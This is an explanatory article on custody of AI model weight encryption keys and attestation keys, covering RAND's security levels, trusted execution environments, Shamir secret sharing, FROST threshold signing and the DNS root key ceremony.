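# Key ceremonies and custody procedures for AI model weights and attestation keys

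## What the keys protect and what a key ceremony is

A key ceremony is a scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure for generating, using, moving or destroying an important cryptographic key. The best-known ceremonies are for the key at the top of the internet's domain name system, but companies that issue website certificates hold ceremonies too. Key custody is the standing arrangement between ceremonies, which covers who holds the key or a share of it, where the devices are kept, and the rules for using them. In artificial intelligence, such procedures make sense for keys that encrypt model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and for keys used to sign attestations, which are statements about how a developer trained a model or what software a machine is running.

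*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, focuses on the weights because a thief who has them needs very little else to run the model. The thief needs computing power, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief also needs to know the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work that out from the weights themselves. Producing the weights cost far more, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief can use the stolen model without restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recover the copy. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

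The weights of a frontier model already took up terabytes in 2024, which helps the defender because terabytes are slow to copy out of a data centre and the traffic is easier to notice. Storing the weights only in encrypted form gives up part of this advantage, because the critical secret becomes a key of typically 32 bytes, which fits on a slip of paper. A thief still needs the encrypted file as well. In return, the developer can lock the key inside a tamper-resistant device or divide it among several people, and neither is practical with the weights themselves.

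### Encryption, signatures and certificates

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble data and to unscramble it. The scrambled version, or ciphertext, is useless without the key, and if the cipher is sound and the key is 256 bits long, nobody can find the key by trying every possibility. The key that directly encrypts a weight file is the data key. Large systems then add further keys in layers:

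```
root key --encrypts--> wrapping key --encrypts--> data key --encrypts--> weight file
```

To open the file, a system uses the root key to recover the wrapping key, the wrapping key to recover the data key, and the data key to decrypt the weights. The layers exist mostly for convenience. A developer who wants to change the wrapping key has to re-encrypt only a few 32-byte data keys, not terabytes of weights. One wrapping key can also protect many data keys, so each file, or each part of a file, can have its own. The drawback is that anyone who can use the root key and has access to the encrypted keys and files below it can open everything.

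A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In practice, the signer computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes, and signs the hash. A valid signature proves that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this data. It does not prove that the data is true or when it was signed.

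The person checking also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or device, and a certificate chain links several of these. A chip manufacturer, for example, might use its root key to certify a regional or product-line key, and use that key to certify the attestation key in one processor. Someone who already has the manufacturer's root public key can then verify each certificate in turn, down to the one for the processor's key. As in the encryption hierarchy, trust in all the other keys depends on the one at the top, but here the root key signs the keys below it instead of encrypting them.

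### Hardware for keys and hardware for weights

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without revealing them. *Cryptography, rituals and transparency* (2021), from APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, adds that HSMs keep logs and carry tamper checks, so their owners can find out whether anyone has opened or used them. An HSM keeps the key inside the device but does much less to control how people use it, because the device will sign or decrypt whatever a properly authorised user submits, including requests the user should never have made.

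An ordinary HSM also cannot run a large model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that a model's calculations need the actual weight values, and that homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, was not yet practical at that scale. The weights must therefore exist unencrypted in a machine's memory at some point.

The usual answer is a trusted execution environment, or TEE, an area of a processor that the hardware isolates from the machine's operator and from its other software. Even the core of the operating system cannot read a TEE's memory, and the hardware switches off debugging features that would let someone watch the program run. For AI, the isolation also has to cover the accelerators, the separate chips that do most of the arithmetic. Either the accelerator has its own TEE, or the designers attach it to the main processor's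 TEE. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer this approach, called confidential computing, on their clouds.

Isolation is of little use if the wrong program is inside. So the hardware takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the machine or the TEE, and signs it with an attestation key. The result is an attestation. A key broker, the service that releases decryption keys, can use it as follows:

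1. The machine starts up, and its hardware measures the boot process, the operating system and the program that will run the model.
2. The hardware signs these measurements with its attestation key.
3. The broker checks the signature and the certificate chain behind it, and compares the measurements with a list of approved software.
4. If they match, the broker releases the key in a form that only that TEE can read.

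In this arrangement, anyone who steals the attestation key can forge an attestation for their own machine and present it to the broker. If the broker's other checks let it through, the thief receives the key to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore consider the service provider responsible for guaranteeing that the private key used to sign the attestations does not leak.

### Leaking a key and losing a key

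Suppose a thief copies an encrypted weight file in March and obtains its data key in September. In October the developer discovers the theft, generates a new data key and re-encrypts every file. The thief can still decrypt the March copy with the old key, because changing the key protects only copies that the thief has not yet taken. Changing a wrapping key has the same limit if the thief also copied the old encrypted data key. Such a leak is permanent, and although the stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, it keeps any dangerous abilities it has.

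The two thefts can also happen in either order. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) describes a practice called "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an intelligence service collects ciphertext that it cannot yet read and waits until it can decrypt it. The risk of later decryption became more pressing in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threatened the security of encryption, although US authorities called the risk neither immediate nor widespread. If the developer used public-key encryption for the wrapping, the wrapping is probably the weaker point in a store of weights, because public-key methods depend on particular mathematical problems being hard, and officials worry that such problems might be solved.

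A stolen signing key does a different sort of damage, because it lets the thief sign false statements, for instance that a machine is running approved software or that a training run stayed below some limit. The thief can also backdate these statements, because the signer fills in the date. This puts every signature made with the key in doubt, including the honest ones, unless independent evidence, such as an entry in a public log, shows that the signature existed before the theft. The owner can respond by revoking the key, which means publishing a notice that nobody should trust it any longer, and replacing it with a new one.

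Revocation works only if the people and programs that check signatures also check for revocations. It also cannot undo what someone has already done because they trusted a forgery. If a broker has released a data key in response to a forged attestation, revoking the attestation key will stop the next release, but the recipient still has the first data key.

The two kinds of key differ at least as much when they are lost. If a developer keeps its weights only in encrypted form and loses every copy of the data key, or of a key needed to reach it, the weights are gone and the developer must train the model again. If a signing key is lost, its owner generates a replacement and publishes the new public key. The old signatures still verify, because checking them doesn't require the private key. Replacing a root signing key can be slow and awkward, since everyone who relies on it must get the new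 public key, but the owner loses no information.

Because of these asymmetries, the two kinds of key call for opposite approaches to backup. It is often reasonable to keep no backup of an ordinary signing key, since every backup is one more thing to steal and losing the key does little harm. A weight key needs a backup, or the weights need another protected copy under a different key, but either one gives a thief another way to get the weights. How far to go depends on whether the developer judges theft or loss to be worse. A developer that fears theft by a foreign state far more than retraining might accept a real chance of locking itself out.

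### Ceremonies, custody and everyday key management

According to APNIC, a key ceremony consists of "codified acts, and witnesses to see them done properly." Signing or decrypting with a key in an HSM is quick and easy, and the effort goes into the steps before and after. Before anyone touches the key, the participants establish whether the device stayed in its secure place, whether anyone altered it, and whether anyone used it since the last recorded occasion. If they cannot answer one of these questions, they stop. Afterwards they write down what happened, reseal the equipment and publish the recordings.

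Some people at a key ceremony may be custodians, witnesses or both. Each custodian holds a share of a key or a credential needed to use it, which makes it harder for someone to use the key improperly. Witnesses don't need to hold any secret. They observe the ceremony and vouch for what they saw, which makes it harder to misuse the key unnoticed or to give a false account later.

Ordinary access control is a set of rules, normally in software, about which accounts may perform which actions. An organisation needs it whether or not it ever holds a key ceremony, but it has two gaps. First, an administrator who can edit the rules can grant access to anyone, and an outsider who wants to know whether that happened has to trust the organisation's own logs. Second, if someone copied a key when it was created, every later permission check can work perfectly while the copy remains outside the system.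 Only evidence about the key's creation bears on whether a copy was made, and a ceremony exists largely to produce that evidence.

Routine key management by software differs from a ceremony mainly in pace. A key management system creates keys, replaces them on schedule and releases them to machines as those machines start, possibly thousands of times a day, which is too often for a group of witnesses to attend. It makes sense to hold ceremonies for the few keys at the top of the hierarchy, use those keys rarely, and leave the keys below to software. Even a flawless ceremony for a root key doesn't show how well the software managing the lower keys behaves, and a thief would presumably prefer to attack that software.

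### RAND's five security levels

How much of this a developer needs depends on which attackers it expects to face. The usual scale comes from the 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts and a literature review. RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights and estimated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (OC stands for operational capacity). It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the class with the same number. The figures below for people, time and money are upper bounds for a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints them from the RAND report.

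| Level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Measures that bear on keys and encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 | Best-effort encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | All keys in a key management system; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Approval by several people for sensitive interactions |
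| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state bodies (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Confidential computing, when available |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | No alternative access and no system for retrieving keys |

The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL4 also has the protections of the three levels below it. For custody, the important step is from SL2 to SL3, where the threats begin to include insiders. A key management system does not stop an employee who has legitimate access to it, so SL3 introduces approval by more than one person. The summary tables of the five benchmarks do not mention key ceremonies by name.

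At SL4 the emphasis moves from people to hardware. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, the TEE must resist physical attack, run only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and itself generate and store the key that encrypts the weights. For the most dangerous models, they suggest that the owner may want to isolate the weights from the start of training, so that not even the owner can reach them directly. No human custodian would then hold the key. The SL5 rule against key retrieval also keeps the key from people, at the risk of permanent loss described above.

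The definitions are worded more weakly at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most operations. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, and its experts disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also stressed that the routes to the weights are independent. A developer can guard its keys perfectly and still have the weights stolen through a forgotten, less secure copy.

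The 2024 report set out benchmarks but states that it is not a standard. Detailed standards and designs have followed, including the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) and *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026).

Current practice falls short of them. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or just below it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The rating came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither was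 fully at SL3. Anthropic had conceded in August that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers using advanced techniques.

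## Dividing control of a key among several people

RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for several people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights. At least four arrangements fit that description. All make it harder for an insider to act alone, but they differ in where and for how long the whole key exists, and therefore in what a thief has to break into.

### Four arrangements that are easy to confuse

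Dual control requires at least two authorised people to perform an action. PCI SSC, the payment card industry's standards council, adds that no single person may access or use the key material. Split knowledge divides the key itself into shares, so that no one person knows enough to reconstruct it. *Split knowledge*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires that if rebuilding the key takes k shares, someone who knows only k − 1 of them learns nothing about the key except possibly its length.

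An HSM that holds a complete root key and signs only when two officers have both inserted their smart cards enforces dual control. It doesn't provide split knowledge, because the key is undivided, and a thief who defeats the HSM needs neither officer. A key can also be loaded under split knowledge and then used without dual control. This happens when two custodians each type a share into an HSM on the day of installation, and a single operator can use the key from then on.

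Cutting a key into pieces doesn't count as split knowledge, and the card industry's data security standard explicitly rules it out, in the text that Securitm reproduces. Someone who holds four-fifths of a 256-bit key has only about 51 bits left to guess, which a modest computing cluster could do. A sound method for two people is to generate a random string as long as the key, give it to one custodian, and give the other the key combined with that string bit by bit. Neither custodian's string alone reveals anything about the key, but if either string is lost, the key is lost too.

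Requiring multiple signatures shares control without dividing a single key. For example, five officers might each have their own key pair, and a verifying program accepts a statement if at least three of them have signed it. Anyone can see who signed. But every verifying program needs all five public keys and the three-signature rule, and must be updated whenever the officers change. The method also can't divide control of a decryption key.

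In threshold cryptography, the custodians hold shares of one key and use it together without ever assembling it. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes this as a distributed computation that emulates the ordinary algorithm. The output can be a signature that existing software accepts.

| Arrangement | Where the whole key exists | What a verifier sees | Works for decryption? |
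|---|---|---|---|
| Dual control over an HSM | In the HSM, permanently | One signature | Yes |
| Split knowledge with reassembly | Wherever it is created, and again at each use | One signature | Yes |
| Multiple signatures | No joint key; each signer has a separate one | Several signatures | No |
| Threshold cryptography | Nowhere, if the custodians also generate it jointly | One signature | Yes |

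### Shamir's secret sharing

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, there must be a lock for each group of five that only the other six scientists can open. This requires 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

Shamir's solution uses a polynomial instead. Two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. So a dealer, the person or device that splits the key, can hide the secret in a curve and give each custodian one point on it. For a quorum of t out of n, the dealer picks a polynomial of degree t − 1 whose constant term is the secret s and whose other coefficients are random:

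```
f(x) = s + a1·x + a2·x² + ... + a(t−1)·x^(t−1)   (mod p)
```

Custodian i receives f(i). The arithmetic is modulo a prime p, meaning each result is its remainder after division by p. The prime must be larger than both the secret and n.

For example, in a 3-of-5 quorum with p = 17 and the secret 13, random coefficients of 10 and 2 give the polynomial f(x) = 13 + 10x + 2x². The first custodian receives 8, the remainder when f(1) = 25 is divided by 17. The other four receive 7, 10, 0 and 11, calculated the same way from f(2) to f(5).

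Any three of them can find f(0) by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding the results. The weight for custodian i is the product, over the other participants j, of j / (j − i). For custodians 1, 2 and 3 this gives:

```
weight 1 = (2·3) / ((2−1)(3−1)) =  3
weight 2 = (1·3) / ((1−2)(3−2)) = −3
weight 3 = (1·2) / ((1−3)(2−3)) =  1

3·8 − 3·7 + 1·10 = 13
```

Custodians 3, 4 and 5 have different weights (10, −15 and 6) but get the same answer, because 10·10 − 15·0 + 6·11 = 166, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 17.

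A thief who has shares 1 and 2 knows that the secret equals 3·8 − 3·7 + f(3), or 3 + f(3), but doesn't know f(3). If the secret were 0, f(3) would have to be 14; if it were 1, 15; and so on through all 17 possibilities. For each candidate secret, exactly one polynomial matches the two shares (4x + 4x² for 0). Because the dealer chose the coefficients uniformly at random, the shares don't favour any candidate, and the thief knows no more about the secret than someone with no shares.

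For a real 256-bit key, the prime is a little larger than 2^256 and nothing else changes. The argument doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard, so faster computers and new code-breaking methods don't weaken it. Each share is no larger than the secret. A sixth custodian could receive f(6) = 9 without anyone else's share changing. Shamir suggests giving more senior people several points each. In a company with a quorum of three, for example, the president holds three points and can act alone, while a vice-president holds two and needs one colleague.

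### The dealer and the moment of reassembly

Shamir's proof covers the shares while they sit in their separate safes. It leaves two moments when the whole secret is in one place.

The dealer initially knows the whole key and every share. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) lists what the custodians must trust the dealer to do: generate good randomness, delete the secret values after handing out the shares, and keep them confidential. Custodians cannot tell from their shares whether the dealer did any of this. If the dealer kept a copy of the key, it can use the key alone, even in a scheme that requires three of five custodians to act together. Using an HSM as the dealer moves the trust from a person to the device and its firmware, but somebody still has to verify that the device performed these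 tasks correctly.

The key is exposed a second time when its shares are combined. Shamir imagined a company whose executives each carry a magnetic card holding one share, and a cheque-signing machine that accepts any three cards, builds a temporary copy of the signature key, signs, and destroys the copy. He argued that the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret, which is true only between uses. Someone who has altered the machine can make it keep the key the first time three honest executives use it, and can then use the key without the cards. If the key encrypts model weights, one such use could be enough to expose them permanently.

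A dishonest custodian can also exploit reassembly. If custodian 3 submits 11 instead of 10, the calculation gives 14, which doesn't work as a key. Custodian 3 knows this result is exactly 1 too high, so only they learn the real key.

### Checking shares and doing without a dealer

Verifiable secret sharing lets custodians catch false shares. In the version that Connolly and colleagues specify, which Paul Feldman devised in 1987, the dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient of the polynomial. The commitment is a public number g raised to the power of the coefficient. Raising g to a power is easy, but recovering the exponent, known as the discrete logarithm problem, has no known practical solution on an ordinary computer when the numbers are large enough.

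The toy example works with g = 8 modulo 103, because powers of 8 then repeat every 17 steps and the exponents behave like numbers modulo 17. The dealer publishes commitments to 13, 10 and 2:

```
8^13 = 30     8^10 = 93     8^2 = 64      (mod 103)
```

Custodian 3, whose share is 10, computes 30 × 93³ × 64⁹ and gets 93. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this product is 8 raised to 13 + 10·3 + 2·9, which is f(3). It should match 8 raised to the custodian's share, and 8¹⁰ is also 93. If the dealer had sent 11, the custodian would have got 8¹¹ = 23 and known that something was wrong. The same check exposes a custodian who later submits a false share. All five custodians have to confirm that they have the same commitments, because a dishonest dealer could show each person a different set.

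This check can weaken the secrecy of plain Shamir sharing, because the first commitment is g raised to the secret itself. That is harmless for a signing key, since the commitment is just the public key. But if the secret is a symmetric key that encrypts weights, outsiders can try to recover it from the commitment, and a large quantum computer could do so by solving the discrete logarithm problem.

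Verification also doesn't stop the dealer from keeping a copy. For that the custodians need distributed key generation, in which each of them acts as dealer for a small part of the key:

1. Each of the five custodians picks a random polynomial of degree 2 and publishes commitments to its coefficients.
2. Each privately sends every other custodian the value of that polynomial at the recipient's number.
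3. The recipients check these values against the commitments. The group excludes anyone who sent a bad value and cannot correct it in public.
4. Each custodian adds up the values received, plus their own. The total is that custodian's share of the joint key. Multiplying everyone's first commitments together gives the joint public key.

The procedure works because adding polynomials gives another polynomial, whose constant term is the sum of the constant terms. If the five custodians picked 4, 9, 1, 15 and 1 as their constant terms, the joint key would be 30, or 13 modulo 17. Nobody ever computes that sum, and two dishonest custodians in a 3-of-5 group cannot, because they are one share short.

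A custodian who sees all the other commitments before publishing their own can influence the joint public key, so well-designed protocols require everyone to publish a hash of their commitments first. Even with this safeguard, if all five custodians run the same tampered program, its author can learn everything a dealer would have known.

### Threshold signing with FROST

RFC 9591, by Connolly and colleagues, specifies FROST, which produces Schnorr signatures. An ordinary Schnorr signer with private key s and public key Y = g^s picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = g^r. The signer hashes R, Y and the message to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes z = r + c·s. The signature is the pair (R, z), and anyone can verify it by checking that g^z = R·Y^c.

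Only multiplication and addition connect z with the key. The key in turn is a weighted sum of shares, as in 3·8 − 3·7 + 10. So each custodian can compute their own part of z, and somebody else can add up the parts. FROST does this in two rounds, with a coordinator who passes messages and holds no secret:

1. Each participating custodian i generates two nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator the commitments g^d and g^e.
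2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of commitments.
3. Each custodian checks the message and makes sure their own commitments are on the list. They then compute a binding factor b, which is a hash of the public key, the message, the list and their own number. From everyone's binding factors and commitments they compute R, and from R the challenge c.
4. Each custodian returns a signature share, d + b·e + c·(weight)·(key share), and deletes both nonces.
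5. The coordinator adds up the signature shares, checks the resulting signature and publishes it.

Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 sign, the hash gives c = 5, and the nonce parts d + b·e are 6, 2 and 11:

```
custodian 1:   6 + 5·3·8    =  126  →   7   (mod 17)
custodian 2:   2 − 5·3·7    = −103  →  16
custodian 3:  11 + 5·1·10   =   61  →  10
sum:                            33  →  16

R = 8^(6+2+11) = 64                          (mod 103)
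check: 8^16 = 13   and   64 × 30^5 = 13
```

The signature (64, 16) passes, though no machine has held the number 13 as a key.

The nonces keep the coordinator from working out anyone's key share, and RFC 9591 forbids using them more than once. Three signature shares made with the same two nonces but different challenges give an attacker three equations, which can normally be solved for the two nonces and the key share. A FROST signer cannot derive nonces from the message, as Ed25519 does, because a dishonest participant could keep requesting signatures on the same message with different commitments of their own. The binding factor and the challenge would change each time while the honest signer's nonces stayed the same. Nonces could also be reused if someone repeatedly restored a signing machine from one backup made between the two rounds. The binding factor also ties each signature share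 to one message and one list of commitments. Earlier threshold versions of Schnorr lacked this and were open to forgery.

An attacker who controls the coordinator and t − 1 custodians still cannot forge a signature, but can ask honest custodians to sign something they shouldn't. Connolly and colleagues therefore recommend that each signer validate the message. If the custodians' machines approve every request automatically, an attacker who controls the coordinator can get any message signed, however many shares there are.

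A FROST signing attempt fails if even one participant refuses to sign or sends a bad signature share. The coordinator can identify who sent the bad share, and the group can try again without that person. ROAST, a protocol that runs on top of FROST, ensures that the group eventually produces a signature if enough signers are honest.

Two of the FROST variants specified in RFC 9591 produce signatures that existing Ed25519 and Ed448 software can verify. Because such a signature looks like one person's and doesn't show which custodians took part, it is harder to hold them accountable. RFC 9591 is an informational document from a research group, not an internet standard. Like all Schnorr signatures, FROST signatures are not secure against quantum computers.

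### Threshold decryption

The same weights work for decryption. Suppose a developer wants to wrap a data key so that any three of the five custodians can unwrap it. The developer picks a random number r and raises the custodians' joint public key to the power r to get a one-time wrapping key. The developer then publishes A = g^r alongside the wrapped data key. Recovering the wrapping key without knowing r requires raising A to the power of the joint private key.

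Each custodian raises A to the power of their share and returns the answer. With r = 4, the developer's wrapping key in the toy example is 30⁴ = 8, and A is 8⁴ = 79. Custodians 1, 2 and 3 return 79⁸ = 66, 79⁷ = 23 and 79¹⁰ = 9. Whoever collects the answers uses the weights 3, −3 and 1 as exponents and computes 66³ × 23⁻³ × 9 = 8, which is the wrapping key. In a real implementation, each custodian would also attach a proof that they used their real share, because one wrong answer makes the result wrong.

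Threshold decryption keeps the private key divided, but whoever combines the partial results gets the whole data key and can copy it, so the choice of recipient matters as much as the quorum. Brandão and Peralta describe a mode that also keeps the decrypted output divided among the parties, but this helps little with weights because the machine that runs the model has to decrypt them. They also warn that careless use of the low-level operation can create a decryption oracle, a service that an attacker can get to decrypt things it shouldn't. Custodians therefore need to know which file they are unlocking and for whom.

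The scheme above depends on discrete logarithms, so an attacker could copy the wrapped key now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists ("harvest now, decrypt later"). This is a problem for weights that a developer wants to keep secret for a long time. The obvious replacement is ML-KEM, NIST's standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, but Brandão and Peralta call a threshold version "impractically expensive" because the parties would have to compute hash-like functions jointly on secret data. Joint computation of AES, the usual symmetric cipher, is possible but takes a lot of computation. For a backup of the keys to a model's weights, which the custodians will use once a year or never, Shamir shares of a symmetric wrapping key, reassembled inside an HSM, seem like the better choice. This briefly puts the whole key in one device, but it avoids relying on a mathematical problem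 that may not stay hard.

### Where standardisation stands

NIST has no threshold standard yet, but it released a call for threshold schemes on 20 January 2026, after two public drafts. It wants to collect reference material that outside experts can analyse, including specifications, open-source code and performance measurements. The initial report, which NIST expected around 2027, will characterise the submissions and may suggest further processes, but it won't by itself approve a scheme.

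The call requires each team to present a preview before submitting a full package. NIST's project page lists 26 previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third. The third round of talks ended on 13 October 2026. The previews include FROST, several designs for distributed key generation, and at least three threshold versions of ML-DSA, a NIST signature standard that resists quantum attack. Full packages were originally due on 19 October, but that date has slipped, and the project page still lists the deadlines as awaiting confirmation.

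An organisation that sets up a signing quorum now also has to consider that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature and public-key encryption standards by 2035, except in hybrids that pair them with a quantum-resistant scheme. A root key split among custodians with FROST will probably need replacing within the decade. A small group whose verifiers are easy to update can avoid both the wait and the replacement by using multiple ordinary ML-DSA signatures, though the proofs are larger and less convenient.

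### Choosing t and n

A thief needs t of the n shares to reconstruct the key. The owner loses the key once n − t + 1 shares are gone, because fewer than t remain. The same number of custodians can block the key's use by refusing to take part. Shamir recommends n = 2t − 1, as in 2 of 3 or 3 of 5, because the owner can then recover the key after losing t − 1 shares, even if a thief copies t − 1 of the others, which is too few to reconstruct it. Using the key and blocking its use then both require a majority of the custodians.

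To put numbers on this, suppose that over some period a thief obtains each share with probability p and the custodian loses it with probability q, independently of the other shares. Then:

```
P(compromise) = sum over k = t to n        of C(n,k) · p^k · (1−p)^(n−k)
P(loss)       = sum over k = n−t+1 to n    of C(n,k) · q^k · (1−q)^(n−k)
```

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k shares out of n. For a 2-of-3 scheme with p = 5%, the chance that exactly two shares leak is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, and the chance that all three leak is 0.05³. The total is about 0.7%. The table uses p = 5% and q = 10%. Its last column adds a 1% chance that a single cause exposes every share.

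| Quorum | Compromise | Loss | Compromise with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% | 3.2% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.86% | 1.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.02% | 0.27% | 1.0% |

Requiring 3 of 5 key holders instead of relying on one makes both theft and loss of the key much less likely. Moving from 3 of 5 to 4 of 5 lowers the chance of compromise by about 0.11 percentage points but raises the chance of loss by about 7.3 points, so it makes sense only if theft would do more than roughly 65 times as much harm as loss. That may well be true for a signing key that its owner can replace in a week. It could also be true for weights that a hostile state wants, especially if the developer keeps a second protected copy.

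In the last column, which assumes a 1% common cause, that cause accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk in a 3-of-5 arrangement. Adding two custodians and requiring four shares cuts the risk from independent causes sixfold but lowers the total only from 1.1% to 1.0%. The money would be better spent on making the shares more independent, for instance by using different card models, buildings and employers. A rule for payment card PIN keys, reproduced in Securitm's *PIN Security Requirements*, addresses one version of this problem by requiring that nobody with access to one share can get enough others to reach the threshold. The rule applies to custodians and to anyone else with access, such as a facilities manager with a master key to every safe.

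The inputs are guesses, and the result depends heavily on the period they cover. If the 5% is an annual figure and the shares stay the same for five years, a thief has about a 23% chance of getting any given share, and the chance of compromise for a 3-of-5 scheme rises from 0.12% to 8%. A thief can accumulate shares over time unless the custodians periodically replace the whole set with new shares of the same key.

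Some threshold protocols restrict the choice further. Brandão and Peralta ask designers to state the number of dishonest parties a scheme can withstand separately from the number who must take part, because the two don't always differ by one. Some schemes are secure only if more than half of the parties are honest, and some require more than two-thirds. In others, the work grows with the number of possible quorums, which is 10 for a 3-of-5 scheme but more than 150 million for a 15-of-30 scheme.

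## Generating a key before witnesses

Requiring a quorum to use a key does not protect it if someone copied it when it was created. The best-documented attempt to show outsiders that nobody copied a key is the ceremony for the key at the top of the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses.

### What the DNS root key signs

The original DNS had no strong way to check that an answer was genuine. The DNSSEC extensions add digital signatures, which form a chain much like a certificate chain. A resolver, the program that looks up names for users, already has the public half of the root's key signing key (KSK) and starts from there. The KSK signs the root's zone signing keys (ZSKs), and a ZSK signs the contents of the root zone. Those contents include hashes of the keys for top-level domains such as .com, whose operators continue the chain.

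Verisign, a US company, holds the zone signing key (ZSK) and uses it daily. The key signing key (KSK) belongs to IANA, the part of the internet naming organisation ICANN that manages the root. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (eighth edition, 2025) bars anyone who helps control one of the two keys from helping control the other.

IANA needs the KSK only four times a year. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains that Verisign prepares a file of public keys for the coming quarter a month or two before each ceremony. IANA then signs nine sets of keys, one for each ten-day slot, and Verisign runs the root for three months while the KSK stays in a safe.

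IANA generated the current root key-signing key (KSK) in Culpeper, Virginia, on 26 April 2024, at its *Root KSK Ceremony 53 Day 2* (2024). It began signing with that key on 11 October 2026, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, Japan's domain registry.

### People, rooms and safes

IANA keeps the root zone key-signing key (KSK) at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people to attend when a key is generated. IANA has since replaced that edition, but the 2024 edition lists the same roles.

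| Role | What they do or hold | Staff? | Needed to generate a key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony Administrator | Carries out the script; holds a guard key to the deposit boxes | Yes | 1 |
| Internal Witness | Checks each step against the script and records departures from it | Yes | 2 |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | Knows the combination of the equipment safe | Yes | 1 |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | Knows the combination of the credentials safe | Yes | 1 |
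| Crypto Officer | Holds the key to one deposit box | No | 3 of 7 |
| System Administrator | Runs the door locks and cameras | Yes | 1 |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Keeps a share of the key that encrypts the backups | No | 0 |

IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* adds an outside auditor, a Verisign representative and a second administrator to the list of participants for a normal ceremony. IANA also tries to bring four Crypto Officers in case one cannot perform their duties.

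The safes are in a cage that is accessible only through the ceremony room, and the administrator and an internal witness must enter the cage together. The equipment safe holds the HSMs, and the credentials safe holds the deposit boxes. Each box contains an officer's smart cards in a tamper-evident bag with a serial number, and opens only with both the administrator's guard key and the officer's own key. Reaching and activating an HSM takes at least seven people in four roles.

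Crypto Officers are volunteers from the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign and aren't contractually required to attend. They take home only a box key, and the smart cards stay in the building. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), one of these volunteers describes the job as half keyholder and half observer. As observers, they mostly check seals and serial numbers, while ICANN staff do the signing.

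### The ceremony in order

1. IANA's staff write a script. When a new HSM arrives, they compare the serial numbers of the device and its bag with numbers that the manufacturer sent separately.
2. On the day, the administrator sets the clocks from a reliable source, so that everyone's notes and the machines' logs agree.
3. The two controllers open the safes, and the officers open their boxes. The participants compare the bags with the record of the previous ceremony.
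4. The administrator starts a computer that has no network connection, using a known system image. The staff check the image by its hash.
5. Three officers' cards go into the HSM one at a time, which activates it.
6. The HSM generates the key pair. The administrator announces the fingerprint, a hash of the new key, to the witnesses.
7. The administrator exports the public key and makes two encrypted backups for every site, including this one, then deactivates the HSM.
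8. The staff restore the backup onto every other HSM at the site.
9. Before anyone leaves, the equipment and cards go into new signed and sealed bags and back into the safes.
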